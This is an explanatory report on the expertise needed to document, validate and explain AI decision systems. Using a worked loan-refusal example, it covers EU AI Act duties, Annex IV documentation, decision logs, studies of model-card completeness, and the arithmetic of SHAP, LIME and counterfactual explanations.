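# The technical expertise needed to document, review and validate the logic of AI decision systems

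## What has to be understood, by whom and under which rules

An AI decision system is a combination of software, data and people that an organisation uses to make decisions about individuals, such as whether to lend to them, interview them, pay them a benefit or treat them. Its core component is a model, which turns information about a person into a score, a category, a text or a recommendation. Banks have worked with simple models of this kind for decades. Newer models are much harder to understand, yet lawmakers, above all in the European Union, have created duties that depend on somebody understanding them. An organisation may have to record how its system works, have it tested by people who did not build it, explain a result to the person who received it, and appoint someone to monitor the system in use.

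### A loan application from start to finish

Suppose a woman applies online for a €10,000 loan to repair a roof. She enters her income, employer and debts, and the bank buys her credit history from an agency. Software converts this information into features, the inputs the model uses, such as debts as a share of income or the number of missed payments in the past two years. Someone at the bank chose those features, and someone decided what happens when a field is blank. The model estimates how likely she is to repay. The bank sets a cut-off and refuses applications that score below it, sends those just above it to a loan officer, and makes offers to the rest. A separate program looks for forged payslips, and another sets the interest rate.

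Most of this chain lies outside the model. An out-of-date credit file can get the application rejected, and so can a loan officer who never disagrees with the score, but a reviewer who examined only the model would find nothing wrong in either case. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) also cover the wider chain. They treat several linked AI components as one system where their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual, and they treat AI agents that act in concert the same way.

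The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest requirements on systems it classes as "high-risk". These include systems that score a person's creditworthiness because, according to the Act's preamble as republished by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, such scores determine access to money, housing and electricity and may perpetuate discrimination. Under the draft guidelines, adding a human reviewer is not enough to take a bank's system out of the class. Credit scoring for a holiday loan falls outside it, as does a program that only sets prices. The forgery detector is also excluded, even when its output feeds the credit assessment, so one of the components that can stop the roof loan may carry none of the high-risk duties.

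### What a reader can see in three kinds of model

Suppose first that the bank uses a points table, or scorecard. The applicant gets 45 points for her income, 50 for six years with one employer, 30 for the size of her debts and 20 for two missed payments. That makes 145, against a cut-off of 160. (The figures are invented; the form is standard.) The points usually come from logistic regression, a statistical method that finds, from past loans, the weights *b* in

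ln(odds of repayment) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

where each *x* is a feature. Points are these weights on a friendlier scale. If the designers chose the scale so that every 20 points double the odds, and 160 points stand for odds of 20 to 1, then 145 points stand for 20 × 2^(−15/20), or about 12 to 1, a chance of default just under 8%. A clean payment record would have earned 60 points instead of 20 and brought her to 185. Anyone who holds the table can do this sum with a pencil, and the same sheet shows both the general rule and her particular result.

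The German Banking Industry Committee's *Key Considerations for the Implementation of the AI Act* (2026) relies on this property, namely that the effect of each variable follows from the model's parameters and anyone can reproduce the result. The committee lobbies for lighter regulation, but it is right on this point. It also concedes that a regression is part of an adaptive system when it sits at the end of a pipeline in which other software keeps generating and reshaping the features. The reader can then no longer learn much from the table alone. Legible weights may also be poor ones, for example because the past loans came from a different sort of borrower.

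Bankers and civil liberties campaigners disagree about whether a points table counts as AI. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) exclude systems that improve or speed up established optimisation methods, "such as linear or logistic regression methods". Bankers read that as an exemption for scorecards, and the German committee fears that the EU's AI Office may withdraw it. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties argues in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* that logistic regression comes within the Act once an organisation uses it for decisions about people. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. If the bankers' reading prevails, the systems that are easiest to understand will fall outside the Act but remain subject to the banking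 rules on models.

The logic becomes harder to follow if the bank replaces the table with a larger trained model, such as a neural network or several hundred decision trees whose outputs are added together. A single decision tree is easy to follow because it is a chain of if-then questions. *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper by Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), counts such trees among the models that a person can read directly, along with additive models, which give each feature its own separate effect. With several hundred trees, the bank can still inspect every branch, but the effect of two missed payments now depends on income, age of the account and much else, so no single number describes it. The paper cites a limit of about seven rules or nodes on what people can take in, and even if that figure is inexact, hundreds of trees exceed the limit.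 It also states that nobody can conclusively attribute a deep neural network's output to particular combinations of inputs.

The only remaining way to learn how the model behaves is to experiment with it. A trained model that the bank has frozen will normally return the same score for the same input, so a specialist can change one feature at a time or run a hundred thousand old applications through it. This takes more skill than reading a table. The table also gave the rule itself, whereas an experiment produces a finding about the model, which can be wrong in the usual ways.

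The bank can also give a language model the application file with written instructions and ask for a recommendation. An agent, which is a language model that can also take actions, might fetch the credit history and send the letter. A reader can inspect the instructions, the output and, if the bank keeps one, the log of actions, all in plain English. But the output also depends on billions of parameters and on training data that the bank has probably never seen. The model generates text by drawing at random from a list of likely continuations, so the same file can receive different answers on different days. It can give reasons when asked, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that these do not necessarily reflect how the model reached its conclusion.

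EU lawmakers have drawn similar lines between kinds of technology. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added an annex to the AI Act with separate codes for expert systems, machine learning, generative AI and emerging technologies, including agents. An outside body that wants to certify high-risk systems must state which codes it is applying for, so that it assesses only the kinds of system it is competent to assess. The lender in the example does not have to deal with such a body, because among the stand-alone high-risk uses, outside certification currently concerns only biometric systems.

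### Three things called "logic"

If the applicant asks for the logic behind her refusal, the bank's staff could give her three different true answers. A manager might describe the procedure, in which the bank automatically refuses scores below 160, sends scores from 160 to 175 to a loan officer, and makes an offer above that. A modeller might describe how the model behaves in general, such as that two missed payments cut any applicant's odds of repayment to a quarter of what they would be with a clean record. A case handler might explain her particular result by saying that her missed payments took 40 points off her score and she fell 15 points short.

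Having one of these answers does not give you the others. Suppose the bank raised the cut-off from 140 to 160 a month before she applied. Her record and the model are the same, but she would have met the old cut-off, and an account that mentions only her missed payments leaves out something she would want to know. Conversely, a tester who knows why one woman was 15 points short still knows almost nothing about whether the model treats missed payments sensibly across all applicants.

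Legal texts do not always make clear which sense applies. EU data protection law refers to "the logic involved" in an automated decision, a phrase that the Court of Justice had to interpret in its 2025 Dun and Bradstreet judgment. The AI Act is more specific. In the European Commission's consolidated text, Article 86 entitles a person to an explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. This covers the procedure and the reasons for one result, but leaves the model's general behaviour largely to documentation and testing. Bank supervisors' guidelines focus instead on the model. As Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise them, they call for a record of the model's theory, assumptions, logic and limitations, and contain little about the customer.

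The literature also distinguishes interpretable from explainable models, and global from local explanations. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call a model interpretable to the extent that a person can understand its inner workings, and explainable to the extent that someone can account for its output to a person. People can explain any model they can interpret, but the reverse does not hold. The bank may be unable to follow its model's several hundred trees and still correctly tell the applicant that she would have reached the loan officer with one fewer missed payment. Both properties come in degrees, and how much is enough depends on who is asking. A global explanation describes how the model behaves overall, while a local one accounts for a single output. Developers, testers and regulators mostly need global explanations, but the refused applicant needs a local one.

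Official bodies do not agree on this vocabulary, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues collected their definitions. US banking agencies define explainability as how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs, which is close to what others call interpretability. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority defines it as the degree to which people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms. The OECD focuses on enabling the people affected by an outcome to understand it. NIST, the US standards institute, swaps the two words, using explainability for how a system reached a decision and interpretability for why it did so and what the decision means to the user. As a result, a vendor who promises an "interpretable" product in NIST's sense has promised a meaningful account of the output, while the bank's validator, reading the contract in the other sense, expects to be able to examine the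 model's inner workings.

### Who needs to know what

The developer builds the model and needs to know whether it works on new cases. The validator, who had no part in building it, checks whether it is sound for its particular use and where it fails. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* calls this work "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people who combine the expertise to find faults with the independence to report them and enough standing in the organisation to get the model changed.

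An auditor examines the system, or the organisation's handling of it, against stated criteria. In the Federal Reserve's scheme, a bank's internal auditors judge whether the validators did rigorous work, without repeating the validation. That is a narrower question, but auditors still need to be able to recognise a bad validation to answer it.

The overseer watches the system in daily use and has perhaps a few minutes per case to decide on the spot whether to accept the output for this person. The supervisor, meaning the public authority, asks whether the firm has its risks under control and can prove it. The affected person wants to know why the decision went as it did, whether it was fair and how to contest it, which is roughly how BEUC, the European consumer federation, puts it in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). One document is unlikely to serve all six.

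EU law also distinguishes between the provider, which supplies an AI system, and the deployer, which uses it. Knowledge of the system tends to stay with the provider. Credit agencies complicate this division. In the draft guidelines, the Commission describes an agency that deploys a scoring system and passes the scores to a lender, who then makes the decision. Article 86 gives the applicant a right to an explanation from the deployer who took the decision. In this arrangement, it is not obvious which firm she should ask, or whether that firm could answer.

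### The duties and their dates

The table gives one rule for each duty. The documentation rule is in the amended text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and the oversight rule is Article 14 in the European Commission's consolidated text.

| Duty | Who carries it | What it requires | A rule that imposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Provider | Technical records from which authorities can assess compliance | AI Act, Article 11 and Annex IV |
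| Validation | Bank | Independent validation and testing of risk models | Basel Core Principle 15, an international standard for bank supervision |
| Audit | Very large online platform or search engine | Independent audit | EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 |
| Explanation to individuals | Deployer | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | AI Act, Article 86 |
| Human oversight | Provider, then deployer | A system that people can understand, override and stop | AI Act, Article 14 |

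These rules differ in force and scope. National supervisors apply the Basel principle. In the United States, the Federal Reserve's SR 26-2 is guidance, and banks will not face supervisory criticism solely for departing from it. The audit rule does not apply to lenders. New York City's Local Law 144, which covers automated hiring tools, is closer to the decisions discussed here.

Most of the AI Act's duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply to stand-alone systems, such as credit scoring, from 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and the EU legislature postponed the dates in July 2026. The requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. A system already on the market on the relevant date is exempt from the high-risk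 rules until its design changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A lender that installs a scoring model before 2 December 2027 and does not significantly change its design could therefore avoid these duties for years.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the Act covers only high-risk systems. The legislature postponed the article that defines those systems, but not Article 86 itself. The right therefore probably has little practical effect before December 2027, though the amending regulation does not state this explicitly.

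The same amendments softened the general duty on staff skills. Employers previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI had sufficient "AI literacy". They must now take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The written standard remains higher for people who oversee high-risk systems, because Article 26 requires deployers to choose people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". The Act does not specify what competence is necessary to oversee a scorecard or an agent.

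There are reasons to doubt that the people who carry these duties have the skill to perform them. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in which half of the responding firms reported only a partial understanding of the AI technologies they use, because they rely on other companies' models. They also expect supervisors to need retraining, and note that even models people can in principle read may be hard to understand. Bank guidelines call for the closest scrutiny where a model is complex and the stakes are high, which is where understanding is scarcest.

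## Writing the documentation

A validator testing a loan model and a case handler explaining a refusal both depend on what the system's developers wrote down while building it. The AI Act makes the provider responsible for this documentation. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, contains the current wording. Article 11 requires the provider to draw up technical documentation before the system goes on the market or into service, and to keep it up to date. The documentation must demonstrate that the system complies and give authorities the information they need to assess compliance, "in a clear and comprehensive form". Annex IV lists the minimum contents. Under Article 18, the provider must keep the documentation available to authorities for ten years.

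Nobody outside the provider has to read the file for a credit-scoring system before launch. Under a procedure called internal control, the provider examines its own documentation and checks that its design process matches it. A poor file can therefore go unnoticed until an authority asks for it, perhaps years later, when the people who built the model have left.

### What Annex IV asks for, and who knows it

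Suppose the bank in the loan example built its own scorecard, making it both provider and deployer. (A bank that buys its model depends on the vendor for much of what follows.) Annex IV opens with a general description of the system: its intended purpose, its version and how that relates to earlier ones, the surrounding hardware and software, the user interface and the instructions for use. Engineers can supply most of this, but the lending business needs to define the purpose, specifically enough to show which uses it excludes. "Assessing creditworthiness" excludes almost nothing. "Estimating the chance that a private applicant for an unsecured loan of up to €25,000 will fall three payments behind within a year" clearly excludes business loans.

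Design choices are harder to write down. The annex requires a description of the system's general logic, the key choices with their rationale and assumptions, what the designers optimised for, how much each parameter matters, and the trade-offs they accepted to comply. Only the developers know these things, and they forget them. They may have to explain, for example, why the scorecard counts missed payments over two years and not three, or what they assumed about an applicant who left the employer field blank. This requires enough statistics to know which choices affected the results. The developers also need to be candid about their reasons, since they may have chosen two years because that figure was already in the database.

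The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, asks for more. The checklist in its *Documentation* includes the specifications the organisation considered and rejected, why it rejected them, and who set the final ones. An organisation that cannot use a highly interpretable model should record why. The checklist is guidance, and the ICO expects less detail for a film recommender than for a recruitment system. But the rejected options are worth including in any high-risk file, because a reader can only judge the reasons for a choice by comparing it with the alternatives.

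Annex IV calls for datasheets that cover the data's provenance, selection, labelling and cleaning. Article 10 adds the assumptions about what the data measure, and any known gaps. Data engineers know the pipeline, but they may not know what counted as a default in loan records from eight years ago, though the collections department might. Whoever writes this part has to interview people and understand lending well enough to notice who is missing from the data, such as applicants the bank turned down, who never had a chance to show whether they would repay.

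The training record is the most mechanical part. It covers the methods and steps, any pre-trained systems or tools from third parties, how the software components feed into one another, and the computing resources. The modellers know these details, and software can record much of this automatically, including the settings and the exact version of the code, if the modellers set it up before the first training run. This setup requires software engineering skills more than writing skills.

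Several entries cover performance. The provider must describe its tests, test data and metrics, including possible discriminatory effects, and attach test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. It must also give the expected accuracy, both overall and for the specific groups on whom it intends the system to be used, and explain why its metrics are appropriate. Testers can produce the figures, but explaining the choice of metric takes someone who understands the consequences of each kind of error. In lending, for example, refusing a good borrower and lending to a bad one have different consequences, but a single accuracy figure combines the two errors.

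The annex also requires an assessment of the oversight measures, including technical aids that help people interpret the output. Developers know what appears on the screen, but only the loan officers and their managers know whether an officer has four minutes per case and never opens the second tab, so somebody has to watch them work before writing this entry. The officers rely on the instructions for use. Damen, Wiersma and colleagues argue in *Explainable AI for EU AI Act compliance audits* that deployers without specialist knowledge of AI should be able to understand the documentation they receive. The provider therefore has to describe the system's limits twice, once for an authority's experts and once for loan officers.

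Finally, the provider describes the changes it planned in advance, those it has made over the system's life, and how it will monitor performance after launch. Operations staff know about new software releases, but they may not hear about a new cut-off if a credit committee agrees on it and somebody edits a number without changing any code. To record such changes, the provider needs change control, which means deciding beforehand which changes need an entry and blocking any that lack one. Security and compliance staff handle most of the remaining items, such as cybersecurity and the list of technical standards applied.

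Since nobody holds all this knowledge, published templates split up the writing. *TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025) provides separate templates for data, model and application teams, with cross-references so that no team has to copy another's facts. Lucaj and colleagues found it hard to include the necessary technical, legal and ethical detail while keeping the text readable. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) turns Annex IV and Articles 9 to 15 of the Act into guiding questions for a recruitment system. Punzi's group, which included staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, wrote the questions because the Act offers little operational guidance.

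There is little evidence so far that either tool produces better files. Lucaj and colleagues tried theirs on a data set of skin tones, a model that picks out human silhouettes in photographs and a safety system for construction sites, none of which makes decisions about loans or jobs. Punzi and colleagues give a simplified worked example and leave empirical evaluation to later work.

Smaller firms may supply the same information in less detail. Small and medium-sized enterprises could already provide the Annex IV elements "in a simplified manner", on a form that the European Commission has to draw up. In 2026, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 extended this option to small mid-caps, companies that have outgrown the small-business category but, according to its preamble, face similar administrative burdens. Firms that choose this option must use the Commission's form, and certification bodies must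 accept it. The amendment did not remove any element from Annex IV, so a small lender still needs someone who knows why the scorecard looks back two years.

### Records made while the system runs

Annex IV covers the system as a whole, so the bank also needs records from daily use to reconstruct a decision about a particular applicant. Article 12 requires that high-risk systems be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and substantial modifications and monitor how the system operates. It requires specific fields only for certain biometric systems: the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The Act has no such list for lenders, so the provider has to work out whether the log should include the score, the cut-off or the loan officer's name.

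Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose. The minimum is six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The technical documentation must be kept for ten years. An employer could therefore still have a full description of its hiring tool but no record of how the tool handled an application from the previous winter. Banks keep both kinds of record under financial services law, so their retention periods depend on that law.

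The log is of little use unless the bank also knows which version of each component was running. The ICO asks organisations to track every update to a model, so that they can explain how a given version reached a decision and why another might have decided differently. Lucaj and colleagues recommend freezing each version of the documentation too, so that nobody can edit the description of a model after it has made decisions. Thresholds need similar records, with the date, the reason and the approver's name.

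When a loan officer overrides the system, the bank should record what the officer saw, what the officer decided and why. It should also record the cases in which the officer agreed with the system, because it needs them to calculate how often officers disagree. That rate is one of the few available signs that officers are reading the applications.

Logging appears to be patchy in practice. Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, studied 85 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, all of which showed some concern for matters such as privacy, fairness or explainability. Of the projects' 5,733 calls to software libraries specialised for these purposes, 89.3% concerned privacy and only 2.1% fairness. Developers commonly logged performance, but they did not routinely log fairness measures or the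 values that explanation tools compute for each feature. Projects that showed no interest in these matters were outside the sample and probably log even less, though a bank's production systems may log more than open-source projects do. The researchers also surveyed practitioners, but the survey adds little because only 22 people replied, a response rate of 0.8%.

### One refusal, a year later

The applicant for the roof loan scored 145 against a cut-off of 160, and the software refused her without involving a loan officer. Suppose that she complains a year later. An analyst obtains her current credit history, runs the application through the system and gets 165, which is enough to reach a loan officer. This looks like a mistake by the bank, but one of her two missed payments has since dropped out of the two-year window. The scorecard gives 40 points for one missed payment and 20 for two.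 (These figures are also invented.) If the bank has meanwhile lowered its cut-off to 140, even her old score would now pass. To recover the decision that the bank actually made, the analyst needs these entries:

| Entry | In this case | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Application and credit history as received, with dates | Two missed payments | Today's history shows one, and the score rises to 165 |
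| Feature values, and the version of the code that computed them | Debts as a share of income; treatment of blank fields | The analyst cannot tell a data error from a calculation error |
| Model version, with a stored copy of the model | The points table in force that day | A newer table may give a different score |
| Score | 145 | The analyst has nothing to compare a new run with |
| Cut-off, with its date and approval | 160 | At a cut-off of 140, the refusal looks wrong |
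| Results from other components | The forgery check found nothing | A suspected forgery could also explain the refusal |
| Human steps | None | An officer might have overridden a passing score |
| Letter to the applicant | The reasons the bank gave | Nobody can check those reasons against the record |

For a points table, all this fits on a page or two. If the model consists of several hundred trees, the bank also has to store the model file and the software that runs it, because a later release could change the score. If a language model wrote the recommendation, the bank must keep the text, since a second run may produce something different.

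Storing a copy of every credit history also means holding sensitive data about people the bank turned away. The bank therefore has to decide how long after a refusal it can reasonably expect complaints, and delete the data after that.

### How complete existing documents are

Current practice grew out of two proposals by AI researchers. In 2019 Mitchell and colleagues introduced model cards, short summaries of a trained model's intended use, evaluation, performance and limitations. Gebru and colleagues' datasheets, published in 2021, do something similar for data sets, with questions about purpose, composition, distribution and maintenance. Annex IV uses the word "datasheets" in its entry on training data. Both formats help people who want to use a model or data set that somebody else made. As Lucaj and colleagues point out, these formats and later ones don't cover everything the AI Act requires.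 For example, a model card has no obvious place for the bank's cut-off or the work of its loan officers.

Firms have to show Annex IV files to authorities but not to the public, so researchers have studied public model cards, mostly on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam et al., 2025) examined the cards of 500 popular models that classify text as positive, negative or neutral. Four people checked 39 items on each card, and the researchers went by the majority view. About 68% of the cards had no information on the training data, 85% had none on the training process, and 96% had none on bias, risks and limitations. For 23% of the models, a reader could not tell which output label stood for which sentiment.

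Kadasi and colleagues also conclude that 88% of developers overstate their models' performance, but their method does not support this. Almost none of the cards gave details of the test data, so the researchers ran the models on well-known data sets from similar fields, and most scored lower than the scores on their cards. Models often do worse on unfamiliar text, so a score could drop this way even if the developer had reported it honestly. The finding does show that a score is of little use to readers when the card does not identify the test data. About 60% of the models had no reported score.

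The figures depend heavily on the sample. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 Hugging Face cards for a wider range of models. More than 90% covered architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements, about 60% covered uses the model is unsuitable for, and about 20% covered interpretability. In Kadasi and colleagues' sample, 99% of the cards had nothing on unsuitable uses. Part of this difference may come from how strictly each group counted, and many of the less popular sentiment models are probably student or hobby projects.

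*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) covers far more models but in less depth. It scored 97,940 automatically generated "bills of materials" (machine-readable inventories of a model's components), which averaged 54 out of 100. Basic component information was mostly present, but coverage of model-card documentation averaged under 20%. *MetaGAI* (2026) cites an earlier analysis by Liang and colleagues, who found that evaluation and limitation sections were often missing or incomplete. Developers seem to supply the facts that software can export but omit those that require thought.

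Most of these studies measure cards against a template, so a card they rate as complete may still fall short of what the law requires. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) compares cards with AI ethics guidelines, which three earlier studies had not done. But it uses only ten cards, five of them from a group that those studies had singled out for praise, so it cannot show how common the shortcomings are. A complete card does not guarantee a good model either, as Kadasi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between completeness and performance (at most 0.23). Completeness correlated much more strongly with downloads (0.62), perhaps because developers put more work into documenting popular models.

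In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) attribute the gaps partly to working conditions. Developers often work on several projects at once and regard documentation as slow and optional, and the requirements are less clear than in healthcare. Some researchers now use language models to write the cards, as in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026). A language model could fill in fields whose contents are already in the code or a published paper, but it cannot recover an unrecorded reason for a design choice. A plausible guess would be worse than a blank because readers might believe it.

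### Common failures and how to test for them

Text written after the fact can be hard to spot because it often reads better than a record made at the time. It goes straight from problem to solution and omits the versions the team abandoned. A reviewer can check by comparing the document's edit history with the model's release history. Article 11 requires the file to exist before launch, and Annex IV requires dates on the test reports. If the section on design choices first appears a week before an inspection, someone probably wrote it from memory.

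Design choices without reasons are easier to find. The reviewer picks a few features or settings at random and checks whether the file records the alternatives the team considered and the evidence for its choice. An entry that justifies the two-year window as "industry practice" fails this test, because a reader cannot tell what finding would justify changing the window.

Performance figures often come without a description of the population tested. Damen and colleagues trained a small credit model as an illustration and report an accuracy of 74% on 200 loans. If the labels on their results table are right, 165 of those loans were good, so a bank that approved everyone would have been correct 82.5% of the time. The model caught 21 of the 35 bad loans and rejected 38 good ones. Readers can work this out only because the researchers published the full table.

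To check whether a file describes the test sample well enough to support its accuracy figure, the reviewer asks a colleague to find in it who was in the sample, which years the loans came from and how many borrowers defaulted. The colleague then compares that group with last month's applicants. If the file lacks the information for this comparison, the bank has no basis for applying the accuracy figure to its current applicants.

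Documents also stop matching the running version, usually because of small changes that nobody thought worth recording. The bank can check for this automatically by comparing a digital fingerprint of the documented model file with that of the file in use. This comparison covers only the model, so the bank should also run a few dozen stored applications with known results through a copy of the live system. A different cut-off or a new rule for blank fields is likely to change at least one of those results.

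The broadest test is to have an outsider reproduce past decisions from the file and logs alone. The outsider must be able to read code and statistics and must not have worked on the system. Damen and colleagues note that programming is not a core skill of internal auditors, so an audit team may have to borrow someone. The bank selects decisions at random and adds some awkward ones, such as an override, a score just below the cut-off and a case from the week of a model update. The outsider then tries to reproduce the feature values, score, route and outcome without contacting the developers.

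A match is good evidence that the record is complete, but not that the model is sound, because a complete record of a badly designed scorecard will reproduce its bad scores exactly. If the outsider gets stuck, the bank should write down what information was missing and who supplied it. If the same developer has to help every time, the bank should add what that person knows to the file before they leave.

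## What explanation methods compute

An outsider who can reproduce a refusal from the file may still not know why the model gave that score. A points table shows the reason directly, but for a model with several hundred trees, analysts usually turn to an explanation method. This is a procedure that runs the finished model on many altered inputs and turns the results into an account of its output. The best known are SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations. In the 2024 survey of British financial firms that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite, SHAP and simpler measures of feature importance were the most widely used.

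### Three factors and eight scores

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model estimates the risk of default from three yes-or-no factors. An applicant with none of these factors has an estimated risk of 5%. High debt adds 4 percentage points, a short credit history adds 2, and a missed payment adds 6. Having both high debt and a short history adds a further 9, perhaps because past borrowers with both often defaulted. The bank declines anyone whose estimated risk is above 15%.

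That gives eight possible scores. A clean record scores 5%, a short history alone 7%, debt alone 9% and a missed payment alone 11%. A short history with a missed payment scores 13%, debt with a missed payment 15%, and debt with a short history 20%. An applicant with all three scores 26%, so the bank declines her.

One way to find which factor mattered most is to add each one separately to a clean record. The missed payment adds 6 points, the debt 4 and the short history 2. These total 12, but her score is 21 points above a clean record's score. The other 9 points come from an interaction, an effect that appears only when two features occur together. Explanation methods differ largely in how they treat those 9 points.

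### Shapley values

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its members. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) built on earlier work applying the rule to models and introduced a version called SHAP. SHAP treats the model's features as the team and the gap between an applicant's score and a reference score as the winnings.

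The analyst starts from the reference case, here a clean record, and adds the applicant's factors one by one, recording how much each one changes the score. The analyst repeats this for every possible order of the factors and averages each factor's effect.

| Order of adding the factors | Debt | Short history | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt, history, payment | 4 | 11 | 6 |
| Debt, payment, history | 4 | 11 | 6 |
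| History, debt, payment | 13 | 2 | 6 |
| History, payment, debt | 13 | 2 | 6 |
| Payment, debt, history | 4 | 11 | 6 |
| Payment, history, debt | 13 | 2 | 6 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 8.5 | 6.5 | 6 |

Whichever of debt and history arrives later collects the 9 extra points, so over all the orders each gets half. The missed payment, first in the simple ranking, is now last. The general formula for feature *i* is

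φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where *n* is the number of features, the sum runs over every set *S* of the other features, and *v(S)* is the score when only the features in *S* take the applicant's values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. For debt, it is 1/3 when no other factor is present, 1/6 when only the history or only the payment is, and 1/3 when both are. This gives 4/3 + 13/6 + 4/6 + 13/3 = 8.5, as in the table.

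Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values have all three of the following attractive properties. The values add up exactly to the gap (here 21 points), a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's value never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. This is a good argument for the method, but the theorem assumes *v* has already been chosen. Most models cannot run with blank fields, so somebody has to decide what to put in place of the features not in *S*.

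The calculation also takes a lot of computing time, because the number of sets doubles with each added feature and passes a billion at thirty features. For most models, the software evaluates only a sample of the sets, so the result has a sampling error.

### What stands in for a missing feature

Suppose the bank compares the applicant with someone who also has a short history, because most customers at her branch are young. The reference score is now 7% and the gap is 19 points. Although the model and the applicant are the same, the Shapley values become 13 for debt, 0 for the short history and 6 for the missed payment. The short history gets 0 because both people have one, and debt gets all 9 points of the interaction.

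Analysts usually use a group of people as the reference and average the results over its members. If half the group had clean records and half had short histories, the values would be 10.75, 3.25 and 6.

Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, compared eight versions of the Shapley value that differ only in where the replacement values come from. These can come from one fixed reference case, from the whole permitted range regardless of how common each value is, from real applicants, or from applicants with a particular outcome. The last option suits someone who wants to know what separates an applicant from those who got a loan, whereas a validator studying the model in general would probably use a cross-section of all applicants. No version was best on every measure. Using applicants with a particular outcome gave the most concentrated explanations,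 but these also shifted most when the inputs changed slightly.

The analyst must also choose how SHAP handles correlated features. Suppose the bank sends a reminder letter to everyone who misses a payment and to nobody else. The file records the letter, but the model does not use it. The "interventional" version of SHAP fills in missing features without regard to the known ones, so it gives the letter zero credit. The "observational" version fills them in with values that fit the known ones. Since the letter and the missed payment always occur together, this version splits the credit equally between them, even though the model ignores the letter. That is reasonable if the analyst wants to know what information predicts the score, but misleading for someone checking what the model uses.

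The drawback of the interventional version is that it runs the model on people who cannot exist, such as a 20-year-old with thirty years of credit history. The model's output for such people can be almost arbitrary because it had none to learn from. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP observationally and offered independence between features as a simplifying assumption. But people mainly use the interventional version, which is easier to estimate, according to *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025). A reader therefore needs to know which version was used, and the label "SHAP values" alone doesn't identify it.

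### LIME

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, replaces the model with a simpler one that only has to be right near the applicant. The software creates many altered copies of her application and runs the model on each. It gives each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original, and then fits a linear formula *g* to the model's scores *f* by minimising

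Σ π(z) [ f(z) − g(z) ]², with π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²)

where *D* is the distance of copy *z* from the original and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. The analyst also limits how many features may appear in *g*. The coefficients of *g* are the explanation.

The result can depend heavily on σ. Suppose the software runs all eight combinations of the three factors and takes *D*² to be the number of factors removed. With a very wide neighbourhood, the coefficients are 8.5, 6.5 and 6, which match the Shapley values against a clean record only because no interaction involves more than two factors. With σ = 1, they are about 10.6, 8.6 and 6. With a very narrow neighbourhood, they approach 13, 11 and 6, the amounts her score would fall if each factor were removed alone. These total 30, more than the whole gap, because the 9-point interaction between debt and history is counted in full for both.

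With continuous features, a neighbourhood can also be too small. A tree's output is constant between the points where it splits, so changing income by a few euros usually has no effect on the output, and every feature appears irrelevant. A very large neighbourhood includes people whom the model treats differently. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that no faithful linear explanation may exist if the model is highly non-linear even close to the case. They suggest measuring how well the formula fits the altered copies and showing that figure to the user. Without it, the reader cannot recognise a bad fit.

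SHAP and LIME are more closely related than they appear. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's regression calculates Shapley values if it uses one particular set of weights, whereas LIME's own weights are chosen heuristically.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have produced a different result, rather than dividing up the score. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of someone refused a loan on an income of £30,000 who would have received it on £45,000. They look for the "closest possible world", meaning the smallest change that is enough to alter the result.

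For the applicant with three factors, removing the debt lowers the score to 13% and removing the short history lowers it to 15%. Either change reverses the refusal. Removing the missed payment leaves her score at 20%, so the factor that came first in the simple ranking cannot change the outcome by itself.

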